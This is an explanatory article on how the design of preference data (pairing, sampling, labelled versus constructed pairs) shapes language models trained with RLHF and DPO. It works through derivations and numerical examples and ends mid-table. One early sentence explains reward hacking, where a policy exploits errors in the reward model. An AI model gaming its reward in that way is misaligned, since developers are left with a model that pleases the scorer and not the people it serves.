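# How the Design of Preference Data Collection Shapes Language Models Trained on It

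## How comparisons between responses train a language model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to the prompt, and researchers call a model viewed this way a *policy*. Training a policy means changing those probabilities.

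Most of the training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of documents. Pretraining gives the model knowledge but teaches it little about what a useful answer looks like, so developers add further stages, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from comparisons, in which an annotator marks one of two responses to the same prompt as better. Example answers usually cost more to collect than comparisons, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Comparisons can also help a model do better than the example answers it imitated, because they can reward a good response that no demonstrator wrote.

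### One prompt from start to finish

In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response advises the student to apologise, offer a reasonable explanation and name a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it.

To collect preference data, a developer has one or more models generate responses to a prompt. Four responses make six possible pairs, and labels cost money, so the developer selects which pairs to have labeled. An annotator, either a person or an AI model (usually called an AI judge), reads the prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The result is a *preference pair*: the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$. In its simplest form, the record contains only these three items, so training can't use information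 about how hard the annotator found the choice or which other responses were available.

Developers can use the recorded comparisons to train a language model in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use the comparisons to fit a separate model that scores responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the comparisons. With either method, developers usually make the same assumption about where the labels come from.

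### The Bradley-Terry model

The assumption is that every response has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1.1 higher than the other has about a 75% chance, and one that scores 2.2 higher has about a 90% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these chances.

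The logistic formula can be derived from older research on how people choose. Suppose the annotator perceives each response's score plus some random noise and picks whichever looks higher. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the formula follows exactly. Under this model, an annotator who picks the weaker response one time in four is still providing useful data, because the rate of such choices indicates how far apart the two responses' scores are.

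Most preference training uses this model, even though it simplifies preferences. It puts all responses to a prompt on a single scale, so that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that real preferences sometimes form cycles, with C beating A, when different qualities decide different comparisons, and that annotators differ in what they prefer.

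### The RLHF objective and its solution

RLHF begins with a reward model, typically a language model that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Developers fit it by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the preference pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response to prompt $x$ and $y_r$ is the rejected one. If the polite reply was chosen and the reward model scores it 1.1 above the curt one, that pair contributes $-\log 0.75$, or about 0.29. If the model scores the curt reply 1.1 higher instead, the pair contributes about 1.39. Reducing the average therefore pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones.

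The second step trains the policy $\pi$ to do well on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model from which preference training starts. The penalty measures this distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Beta ($\beta$) sets the strength of the penalty.

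The penalty is needed partly because the reward model is an estimate from a finite set of pairs. Without the penalty, the policy would find responses that score well because of errors in that estimate, which is called reward hacking. The penalty also preserves variety, because even with a perfect reward model, the best policy without a penalty would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response.

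This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, write the divergence out as the average it is, so that the quantity to maximise becomes the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. It doesn't, so divide it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and subtract $\log Z(x)$ to compensate. What remains is the divergence of $\pi$ from the normalised denominator, minus a constant that the policy cannot affect. A divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical. The optimum is therefore

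$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If the two replies to the student were the only ones possible, the reference model might give the polite one a probability of 40% and the curt one 60%. If the polite reply's reward is 1.1 higher, its probability rises to about 67% with beta at 1, 86% with beta at 0.5, and only 43% with beta at 10.

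Real prompts have far too many possible responses to compute $Z(x)$, so RLHF approaches the optimum by repeating three steps. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in May 2023. It avoids both the reward model and the trial and error. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives the full derivation, which rearranges the formula for the optimal model to solve for the reward.

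Take logarithms of both sides and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward is now a statement about probabilities: a response has a high reward if the optimal policy makes it much likelier than the reference model does. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is still there, but it is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards. Subtract one response's reward from the other's and it cancels. With $h^*(y)$ as shorthand for the log-ratio, the logarithm of $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ divided by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, what is left is

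$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[h^*(y_1) - h^*(y_2)]\big)$$

This holds for the student's two replies with beta at 1. The probability of the polite reply rose from 40% to 67%, a log-ratio of about 0.51, and that of the curt reply fell from 60% to 33%, a log-ratio of about −0.59. The difference between the two log-ratios is 1.1, which equals the gap in reward that produced the change.

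The last step puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimum and asks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded labels most probable. Write $h_\theta(y)$ for the same log-ratio with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. The loss to minimise is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_c) - h_\theta(y_r)]\big)\right]$$

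This is the reward model's loss with the policy's log-ratios in place of the scores. Training starts with $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both log-ratios are zero and the implied chance of each recorded label is 50%. Each update then pushes towards a higher probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The push is stronger for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

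In theory, RLHF and DPO aim for the same policy, but they learn from different responses. RLHF repeatedly samples new responses from the policy as it changes, while standard DPO uses a fixed set collected beforehand, and its result depends on how well that set covers what the policy might produce. Lambert considers the choice among DPO and its many variants far less important than the initial model and the data.

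### Preference training in 2026

Post-training now combines comparisons with reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards, which *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes as a standard stage. For a verifiable task, a program runs the code or checks the final answer, and nobody compares two responses. Developers working on reasoning and agents often skip preference tuning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning. Preference tuning remains common for general-purpose models. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes a preference stage as part of almost all modern pipelines.

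*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's own account of that model, describes running both methods at once and routing each sample to a checking program or to a reward model. NVIDIA also trains a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data, and then distils its behaviour into the final model along with that of teachers for reasoning, agentic work and vision. DPO is also still used, for example in the open model of the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), although Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, considers it a way to make a solid model but not the best one.

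The amount of human labelling used in this training may be shrinking. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the usual reward model, which gives a single score and needs extensive human annotation, with a language model that judges responses against written rubrics. It reports needing only a minimal set of human annotations. Other developers still rely on human comparisons. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) is also a language model that writes out its judgements, but its training follows a framework built around a set of human preferences.

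### What the designer of the data decides

A developer who relies on a checking program has to make sure that the program is correct and covers the task. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques* (2026) observes that with preference pairs, the concern is instead what biases the annotators have and whom they represent. But the data depends on more than the annotators. The exchange about the late assignment involved at least six decisions, and changing any of them could have produced different data.

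Whoever collects preference data must decide where the responses come from, which might be the model in training, other models or human writers. They must also decide which responses to pair. Comparing a polite reply with a rude one can teach politeness, while comparing it with an equally polite reply that includes an invented illness can teach honesty. Because human labels are the bottleneck, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this selection as a budgeting problem, where the goal is to find the comparisons that would most improve the final policy given money for a fixed number of labels.

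The data also depend on the question annotators are asked. "Which reply is better?" and "Which reply is more likely to get the extension?" may have different answers, and a form that allows ties or collects ratings produces different data again. The information annotators have also matters. They can spot a reply that breaks the course's rules on late work only if they know those rules.

The developer also chooses who annotates. Students and professors may judge the curt reply differently, and an AI judge has its own biases, such as favoring long answers. If several people label the same pair and disagree, the developer has to decide whether to take the majority vote, keep every vote, or model the groups separately.

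### Labelled and constructed pairs

The pairs described so far are *labelled pairs*, in which the developer samples two responses and an annotator then labels one as preferred. For example, in UltraFeedback, an early and widely used open dataset, several models answered each prompt and a stronger model rated the answers.

In *constructed pairs*, the way the responses are produced determines which one counts as chosen, so no judge is needed. For example, each pair in the preference data for Instella-MoE contains a response from Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion. The larger model's response always counts as chosen. A training set can include both constructed and judged pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the data for the DPO stage of the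 open model Olmo 3 include 125,000 pairs constructed from the same two Qwen models, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

The DPO loss treats labelled and constructed pairs the same way, but the order of a pair means something different in each. In a labelled pair, the order records which reply a judge preferred. A judge who only narrowly favours the polite reply will sometimes choose the other one, and over many similar pairs, the frequency of these reversals indicates how narrow the preference is. The order of a constructed pair records which model wrote each reply, so a better reply from the small model is still marked as rejected. Training on constructed pairs can therefore pick up only how much more likely a response is to appear on the chosen side than on the rejected side, which depends on which two models the developer paired.

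## What a set of comparisons teaches the model

Suppose a dataset has 100 records comparing the polite reply to the professor with the curt one, and the polite reply won 75. Training on those records can teach a model that the polite reply is preferred three times in four. It can't teach the model why, because the records would look the same whether those 75 labels came from careful judgements or from a script.

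In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) develop a theory of what information about preferences a set of comparison records contains, wherever the records came from. Researchers usually assume instead that an annotator has Bradley-Terry scores, and analyze how well training recovers them.

### The conditional preference distribution

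Take the records for a single prompt $x$, and write $S(y,y')$ for the share of them in which the chosen response is $y$ and the rejected response is $y'$. Only two kinds of record bear on how $y$ compares with $y'$: those that $y$ won and those that $y'$ won. The *conditional preference distribution* is the first kind as a fraction of both:

$$\omega(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \frac{S(y,y')}{S(y,y') + S(y',y)}$$

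For the polite and curt replies, this is 75 / (75 + 25), or 0.75. The formula also works for constructed pairs. If a large model and a small model each sometimes write the polite reply and sometimes the curt one, then $\omega$ is the share of polite-against-curt pairs in which the large model wrote the polite reply.

This definition separates a dataset into the comparison distribution, which is how often each pair of responses is compared, and the conditional preference distribution, which is how often each response in a pair wins. A developer who keeps the same judge but samples responses differently changes the comparison distribution but not the win rates. Whether this also changes the trained model depends on whether the win rates fit the Bradley-Terry model.

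### When one score per response is enough

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one response beats another are $e$ raised to the difference between their scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a dataset's win rates fit the model exactly when each response to the prompt can be given a positive number $h(y)$ such that

$$\frac{S(y,y')}{S(y',y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

The score is then $\log h$, so odds must multiply along a chain. For example, the student's question might get a third, joking reply. If the polite reply beats the joking one by 3 to 1, and the joking one beats the curt one by 3 to 1, then the polite reply must beat the curt one by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If it wins only 75% of those comparisons, no set of scores fits all three win rates, even though the ranking (polite, joking, curt) is consistent. The Bradley-Terry model therefore requires much more than an absence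 of cycles.

It's hard to check this on real data, where responses run to hundreds of words and few of them appear in more than one pair. But there is a way of producing pairs that guarantees it. Suppose that, once the prompt is fixed, the chosen response comes from one distribution and the rejected response from another, with neither draw affecting the other. Pukdee and colleagues call this positive-negative conditional independence. The share of records with $y$ chosen and $y'$ rejected is then proportional to $p_{\text{chosen}}(y)\, p_{\text{rejected}}(y')$, and the odds become

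$$\frac{S(y,y')}{S(y',y)} = \frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(y)\, p_{\text{rejected}}(y')}{p_{\text{chosen}}(y')\, p_{\text{rejected}}(y)} = \frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(y)/p_{\text{rejected}}(y)}{p_{\text{chosen}}(y')/p_{\text{rejected}}(y')}$$

The right-hand side has the required form, so the Bradley-Terry model fits, and the score is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{rejected}}(y \mid x)}$$

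This holds even when no one judges the responses. In constructed pairs like those for Instella-MoE, a large model writes the chosen response and a small model writes the rejected one. If nobody filters the pairs afterwards, the two responses are independent draws, and a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the large model's probability of writing it to the small model's. A correct answer that the small model rarely gives gets a high score, and so does a turn of phrase that only the large model uses. A mistake that both models make equally often scores zero, which is higher than the score of a good answer that the small model gives more often than the large one.

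If a dataset's win rates fit the Bradley-Terry model, there is some independent dataset with the same win rates. The original dataset doesn't have to be independent, though, and most labelled data isn't.

### The ratio formula for DPO

DPO minimises the same loss as a reward model, with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in the place of the score. When the chosen and rejected responses are independent, the best fit therefore makes $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equal to $\log(p_{\text{chosen}}/p_{\text{rejected}})$, up to a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Solving for the policy gives

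$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{rejected}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, also derived this formula, but by setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero. They also show that the same policy solves the RLHF objective when the reward is $\log(p_{\text{chosen}}/p_{\text{rejected}})$. So on independent data, DPO rewards a response for being more typical of chosen responses than of rejected ones.

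Pan and colleagues slightly overstate the formula's generality when they present it as holding whether or not the Bradley-Terry assumption does. They assume independence "for simplicity", and by Pukdee and colleagues' theorem, independence already implies that the win rates fit the Bradley-Terry model. The formula does not, however, require a judge who has scores in mind.

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The rejected responses come from the reference model, which mostly writes A, and the chosen responses come from a source that writes C more often.

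| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rejected responses | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chosen responses | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Chosen divided by rejected | 0.50 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| Trained policy, beta 2 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Trained policy, beta 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Trained policy, beta 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Trained policy, beta 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

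With beta at 1, the reference and rejected probabilities cancel and the policy reproduces the chosen distribution exactly. With beta at 2, the policy moves only part of the way from the rejected distribution to the chosen one. With beta at 0.5, it moves past the chosen distribution in the same direction. The formula squares the ratios before applying them, so C's factor of 3 becomes 9, and the policy writes C 57% of the time, although C makes up only 30% of the chosen responses.

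Pan and colleagues report that developers commonly set beta between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1, the ideal policy in this example almost always writes C. Real training usually falls short of the ideal. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) attribute this to limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation. The formula therefore predicts the direction of training better than the final result of a given run.

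If only the shares of the rejected responses change, to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and beta stays at 1, the ratios become 0.75, 2 and 0.75, and the trained policy becomes about 0.40, 0.53 and 0.07. C still makes up 30% of the chosen responses, but its probability now falls from 0.10 to 0.07 instead of rising to 0.30. B gains the most, although it was chosen no more often than before. A response that appears often among the chosen ones can still lose probability if it appears even more often among the rejected ones.

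Pan and colleagues draw a different lesson from their formula, namely that the chosen responses matter most and the rejected ones often matter little. Part of their argument is that it's unreasonable to expect a model to produce much better responses than the chosen ones, and they point to the case in which beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model. In that case the chosen distribution really is where training ends up. At the smaller betas in common use, the ideal policy overshoots it, so the formula alone doesn't establish a ceiling. (They also ran experiments on the question, which come up later, in connection with where responses come from.)

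Their argument about rejected responses is sound within limits. If the rejected side swaps one kind of gibberish for another, and the chosen side contains neither, both kinds have ratios near zero before and after the swap, and nothing else changes. The swap in the example mattered because it moved probability onto C, which the chosen source produces often. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) runs the formula backwards, from a desired policy to the data that would produce it, so the choice of rejected responses can also be used as a design tool.

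The formula for the ideal policy includes the reference model, which limits how much comparisons can change the model's behavior. Suppose the reference model writes the curt reply 95% of the time and the polite one 5%, and annotators prefer the polite one by 3 to 1. With beta at 1, the odds of a polite reply rise from 5:95 to 15:95, so the ideal policy is polite only about 14% of the time. Beta would have to be below about 0.37 for the polite reply to be more likely than the curt one.

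Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, analyse such cases and conclude that the two methods then pursue different objectives, with DPO optimising an advantage over the reference model and RLHF aiming at alignment with human preferences. This is hard to reconcile with the derivation of DPO, in which both methods have the same optimum, and Yang and colleagues note that RLHF also favours the losing response here. The problem is better seen as a limit of both methods, because comparisons determine how far the policy moves from the reference model. If the reference model favours the losing response strongly enough, the policy can move by the correct amount and still prefer that response.

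### Testing the independence assumption

The ratio formula can give badly wrong results on labelled pairs, even though it can be computed for any preference dataset using only the number of times each response was chosen and rejected.

Suppose every record compares A with B, and A wins 75% of the time, so the true odds are 3 to 1. A makes up 75% of the chosen responses and 25% of the rejected ones, and B the reverse. A's ratio of chosen to rejected is therefore 3 and B's is one third, so the formula gives odds of 9 to 1.

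The error comes from treating the chosen and rejected responses as independent draws from those tallies. If they were, A would beat B in 56.25% of the records and B would beat A in 6.25%, a ratio of 9 to 1. The remaining 37.5% would compare a response with itself, but the actual dataset contains no such records. Whenever A is chosen, B is rejected, so each win for A appears twice in the tallies, once for A and once against B, and the formula counts both.

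Kim and colleagues give a version of the DPO optimum that avoids the problem. It uses the odds within each pair and leaves the tallies out:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} \left(\frac{\omega(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x)}{\omega(y' \text{ beats } y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model writes A and B equally often and beta is 1, Kim and colleagues' formula gives A a probability of 75%, while the ratio formula gives 90%. Smaller betas widen the gap. With beta at 0.1, the correct odds are about 59,000 to 1, but the ratio formula gives about 3.5 billion to 1. The two formulas agree when the draws are independent. Otherwise, Kim and colleagues' formula is the one to trust, provided the win rates fit the Bradley-Terry model.

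Constructed pairs can also violate independence. Pukdee and colleagues mention the case in which someone makes the chosen response by editing the rejected one. If an editor takes equal numbers of answers with zero, one and two citations and adds one citation to each, answers with one citation make up a third of the chosen responses and a third of the rejected ones, and so do answers with two. The answer with two citations is chosen in every pair that compares the two, although these proportions alone would suggest that they are equally good. A model trained on these pairs would learn that another citation is always an improvement, and since the order never reverses, no finite difference in scores would fit the data perfectly.

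Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking for independence and treating strong violations as a warning that the Bradley-Terry model may not suit the data. But the model can still fit data that strongly violate independence. For example, pairs of A and B that a judge labels are far from independent, yet the Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly.

### When sampling changes the ideal result

Suppose a judge's preferences among the three replies fit the Bradley-Terry model: polite beats joking 2 to 1, joking beats curt 2 to 1, and polite beats curt 4 to 1. If the reference model writes all three equally often and beta is 1, the ideal policy writes the polite reply about 57% of the time, the joking one 29% and the curt one 14%. These percentages are the same whether the developer compares every pair equally often or makes eight comparisons in ten between the polite and joking replies. The tallies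 of chosen and rejected responses differ a good deal between the two plans, but the odds within each pair don't, and of the two, only the odds affect the ideal policy. Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that if the win rates fit the Bradley-Terry model, the best possible fit reproduces them for every pair compared in the data.

The comparisons have to link all the responses, directly or through a chain. If no record contains the curt reply, nothing determines its score, and Pan and colleagues show that the DPO loss then does not directly raise or lower its probability relative to the reference model.

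When the win rates don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, fitting it still returns an answer. Pukdee and colleagues show that the loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + Z\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{observed win rate} \,\|\, \text{predicted win rate}\big)\Big]$$

The average runs over the comparison distribution, and $Z$ is a positive constant. The error for each pair is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed chance of winning and the one that the scores imply. Minimising the loss gives the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data, called a projection, with more weight on pairs that are compared more often. If a perfect fit exists, the comparison distribution does not affect the solution, because every error can be zero at once. Otherwise, the comparison frequencies determine how much error on one pair is accepted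 to reduce the error on another.

A second judge prefers the polite reply to each of the others 60% of the time, and the joking reply to the curt one 90% of the time. These odds don't multiply correctly, because odds of 1.5 for polite over joking and 9 for joking over curt would require polite to beat curt 93% of the time, not 60%.

| | Judge's preference | Fit when all pairs are equally frequent | Fit when 80% of comparisons are polite against joking |
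|---|---|---|---|
| Polite beats joking | 60% | 46% | 58% |
| Polite beats curt | 60% | 74% | 78% |
| Joking beats curt | 90% | 76% | 72% |

When the three pairs are compared equally often, the fitted model ranks the joking reply first, although the judge prefers the polite reply to it in direct comparison. This happens because the best fit matches each reply's total number of wins, and the joking reply wins many comparisons against the curt one. If 80% of the comparisons are between the polite and joking replies, and each of the other two pairs accounts for 10%, the fitted model ranks the polite reply first, even though the judge's preferences haven't changed. These unequal frequencies could arise in practice, since a model that writes the polite and joking replies eight times as often as the curt one would produce exactly this split.

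Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection in synthetic data with 16 possible responses. They started with win rates that fit the Bradley-Terry model and added cycles, giving one response extra wins over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. They kept each response's total wins and the frequency of each comparison the same. Models trained on the original and the altered data approached the same scores. With 131,072 comparisons, their predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data. More data kept reducing the error in the scores but couldn't remove the win-rate error caused by the cycles, because no set of scores can represent a cycle.

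Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study pairs whose two responses are drawn independently from one source that can produce every response. They prove that DPO's ideal result for such pairs is the same under all sampling if and only if the preferences are exactly Bradley-Terry. Most of their analysis concerns identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption, and sampling matters there too. They show that, for any number of responses above two, there are consistently ranked preferences for which the choice of sampling can put the best response in any position except last. Under that method, sampling does not change the ranking if preferences grow stronger as responses get further apart in it. The second judge does not meet this condition, because they prefer polite to curt less strongly than joking to curt.

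Real preferences are unlikely to fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so sampling will usually affect the learned scores even with unlimited labels and a model free to give every response its own score. The effect may be small if the misfit is small. With fewer labels or a less flexible model, sampling matters even for a judge who fits Bradley-Terry perfectly, partly because it affects the margin and connectivity of the comparisons.

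Constructed pairs have no judge to hold fixed while the sampling varies, so a developer who replaces the small model that writes the rejected responses also changes the win rates. The new pairs can fit the Bradley-Terry model as perfectly as the old ones and still lead to a different policy. In the earlier example with beta at 1, changing only the rejected responses lowered C's probability in the trained policy from 0.30 to 0.07.

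## Differential information and the data needed to reach a target model

Developers usually collect comparisons first and learn afterwards what policy results. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead start from the policy the developer wants, the *target policy*, and ask what preference data would lead DPO to it.

In the earlier example, the reference model writes responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the target policy writes them with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, training has to halve A's probability, raise B's by a third and triple C's. Won and colleagues show how to choose the source of the rejected responses so that the preference pairs encode exactly these ratios.

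Their paper has two versions. The first, from May 2025, contains the theorems, the formula for rejected responses, and tests on synthetic data and with the language model Mistral 7B. The October 2025 revision, titled *Differential Information Distribution*, keeps the central definition and the argument for DPO's reward, and adds experiments with the language model Qwen3-4B and results on how probabilities change during training. Its abstract no longer mentions the formula for rejected responses.

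### The differential information distribution

Suppose a filter passes 15% of the reference model's A responses, 40% of its Bs and 90% of its Cs. Out of 100 responses, about 60 are As, of which 9 pass, 30 are Bs, of which 12 pass, and 10 are Cs, of which 9 pass. The 30 that pass are 30% A, 40% B and 30% C, which is the target policy.

Won and colleagues describe the same thing as a Bayesian update. Let $X$ be the event that a response has some property, such as being safe or mathematically correct. They require the chance of $X$ to depend only on the response and not on which model wrote it. Bayes' theorem then gives the reference model's distribution after learning that $X$ holds, and they ask for an $X$ that makes this equal to the target:

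$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, P(X \mid y)}{P(X \mid \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The denominator is the overall share of the reference model's responses that have the property, 0.3 in the example. It is the same for every response, so $P(X \mid y)$ must be proportional to $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$.

The *differential information distribution* (DID) is the distribution of responses that have the property when every possible response is equally likely to begin with. In other words, it is what comes out of the filter when the input is uniform. A uniform input favours no response, so only the pass rates matter, and these are proportional to the ratio of the two policies. Dividing by the sum turns that ratio into a distribution:

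$$q(y) = \frac{\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi^*(y')/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

In the example, the ratios are 0.5, 1.33 and 3, which add up to 4.83. The DID is therefore about 0.10 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.62 for C.

The DID puts most of its weight on C, although the target policy produces B most often. The DID measures relative change, so a response whose probability rises from one in a billion to three in a billion gets as much weight as C.

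Won and colleagues prove that a suitable $X$ exists for any two policies that give every response some probability. They scale the ratios down until the largest is below one, then use them as pass rates. The definition is therefore general, but $X$ needn't be a property anyone would recognise. For two real language models, it would probably be a mixture of differences in accuracy, tone and length. The Bayesian account is an interpretation of the ratio, and it doesn't rule out any change a developer might want to make.

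### The ideal source of rejected responses

Won and colleagues assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model and the rejected ones from some other policy, $\pi_l$, with the two draws independent. These are constructed pairs, and as with all independent draws, the odds that $y$ beats $y'$ in the data are

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_l(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')/\pi_l(y')}$$

DPO predicts odds of its own from the policy in training. When that policy is the target, the predicted odds are

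$$\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y')/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\right)^{\beta}$$

The data lead DPO to the target if these two expressions agree for every pair, which requires

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_l(y)} \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The left side is, up to scaling, the DID for moving from the rejected source to the reference model. The right side is the DID for moving from the reference model to the target, raised to the power beta, so Won and colleagues call this relationship a power law. It requires the reference model to differ from the rejected source in the same way that the target differs from the reference model. When it holds, they say the preferences encode the differential information.

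Solving for the rejected source gives

$$\pi_l(y) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

This is the reference model's probability times a factor, which is the ratio of the reference probability to the target probability, raised to the power beta. With beta at 1, A gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, B gets 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 and C gets 0.1 × 0.333 = 0.033. Dividing by the sum, 1.458, gives an ideal rejected distribution of about 0.82, 0.15 and 0.02. Running the DPO formula forwards on these pairs recovers the target:

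| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses (from the reference model) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rejected responses | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Chosen divided by rejected | 0.73 | 1.94 | 4.38 |
| Reference probability times that ratio | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Trained policy, after rescaling | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

C makes up 10% of the chosen responses and 2% of the rejected ones, but the trained policy writes it 30% of the time. Training changes the model even though the chosen responses are no better on average than what it already wrote. So even at beta 1, the chosen responses don't limit the trained policy, though Pan and colleagues' special case might suggest they do. DPO moves the policy in the direction that leads from the rejected source to the chosen one, and continues past the chosen one. On a logarithmic scale, the reference model lies exactly halfway between the rejected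 source and the target.

Won and colleagues prove that this rejected distribution is the only one that works, given the reference model, the target, beta and chosen responses drawn from the reference model. If the chosen responses come from another source, the ideal rejected distribution changes too. In the previous section's example, the chosen responses came from what is now the target policy and the rejected ones from the reference model, and training with beta at 1 reached the same result. The ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities is the same in both datasets, up to a constant.

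### How bad a rejected response should be

Some researchers recommend a large quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, so that the contrast is clear, while others recommend rejected responses that differ only slightly from the chosen ones. Won and colleagues instead consider only whether the source of the rejected responses reflects the difference between the reference model and the target model.

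Their formula makes the right amount of contrast depend on beta. The table keeps the same reference model and target and changes only beta.

| Beta | Rejected A | Rejected B | Rejected C | How often C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.004 | 97% |
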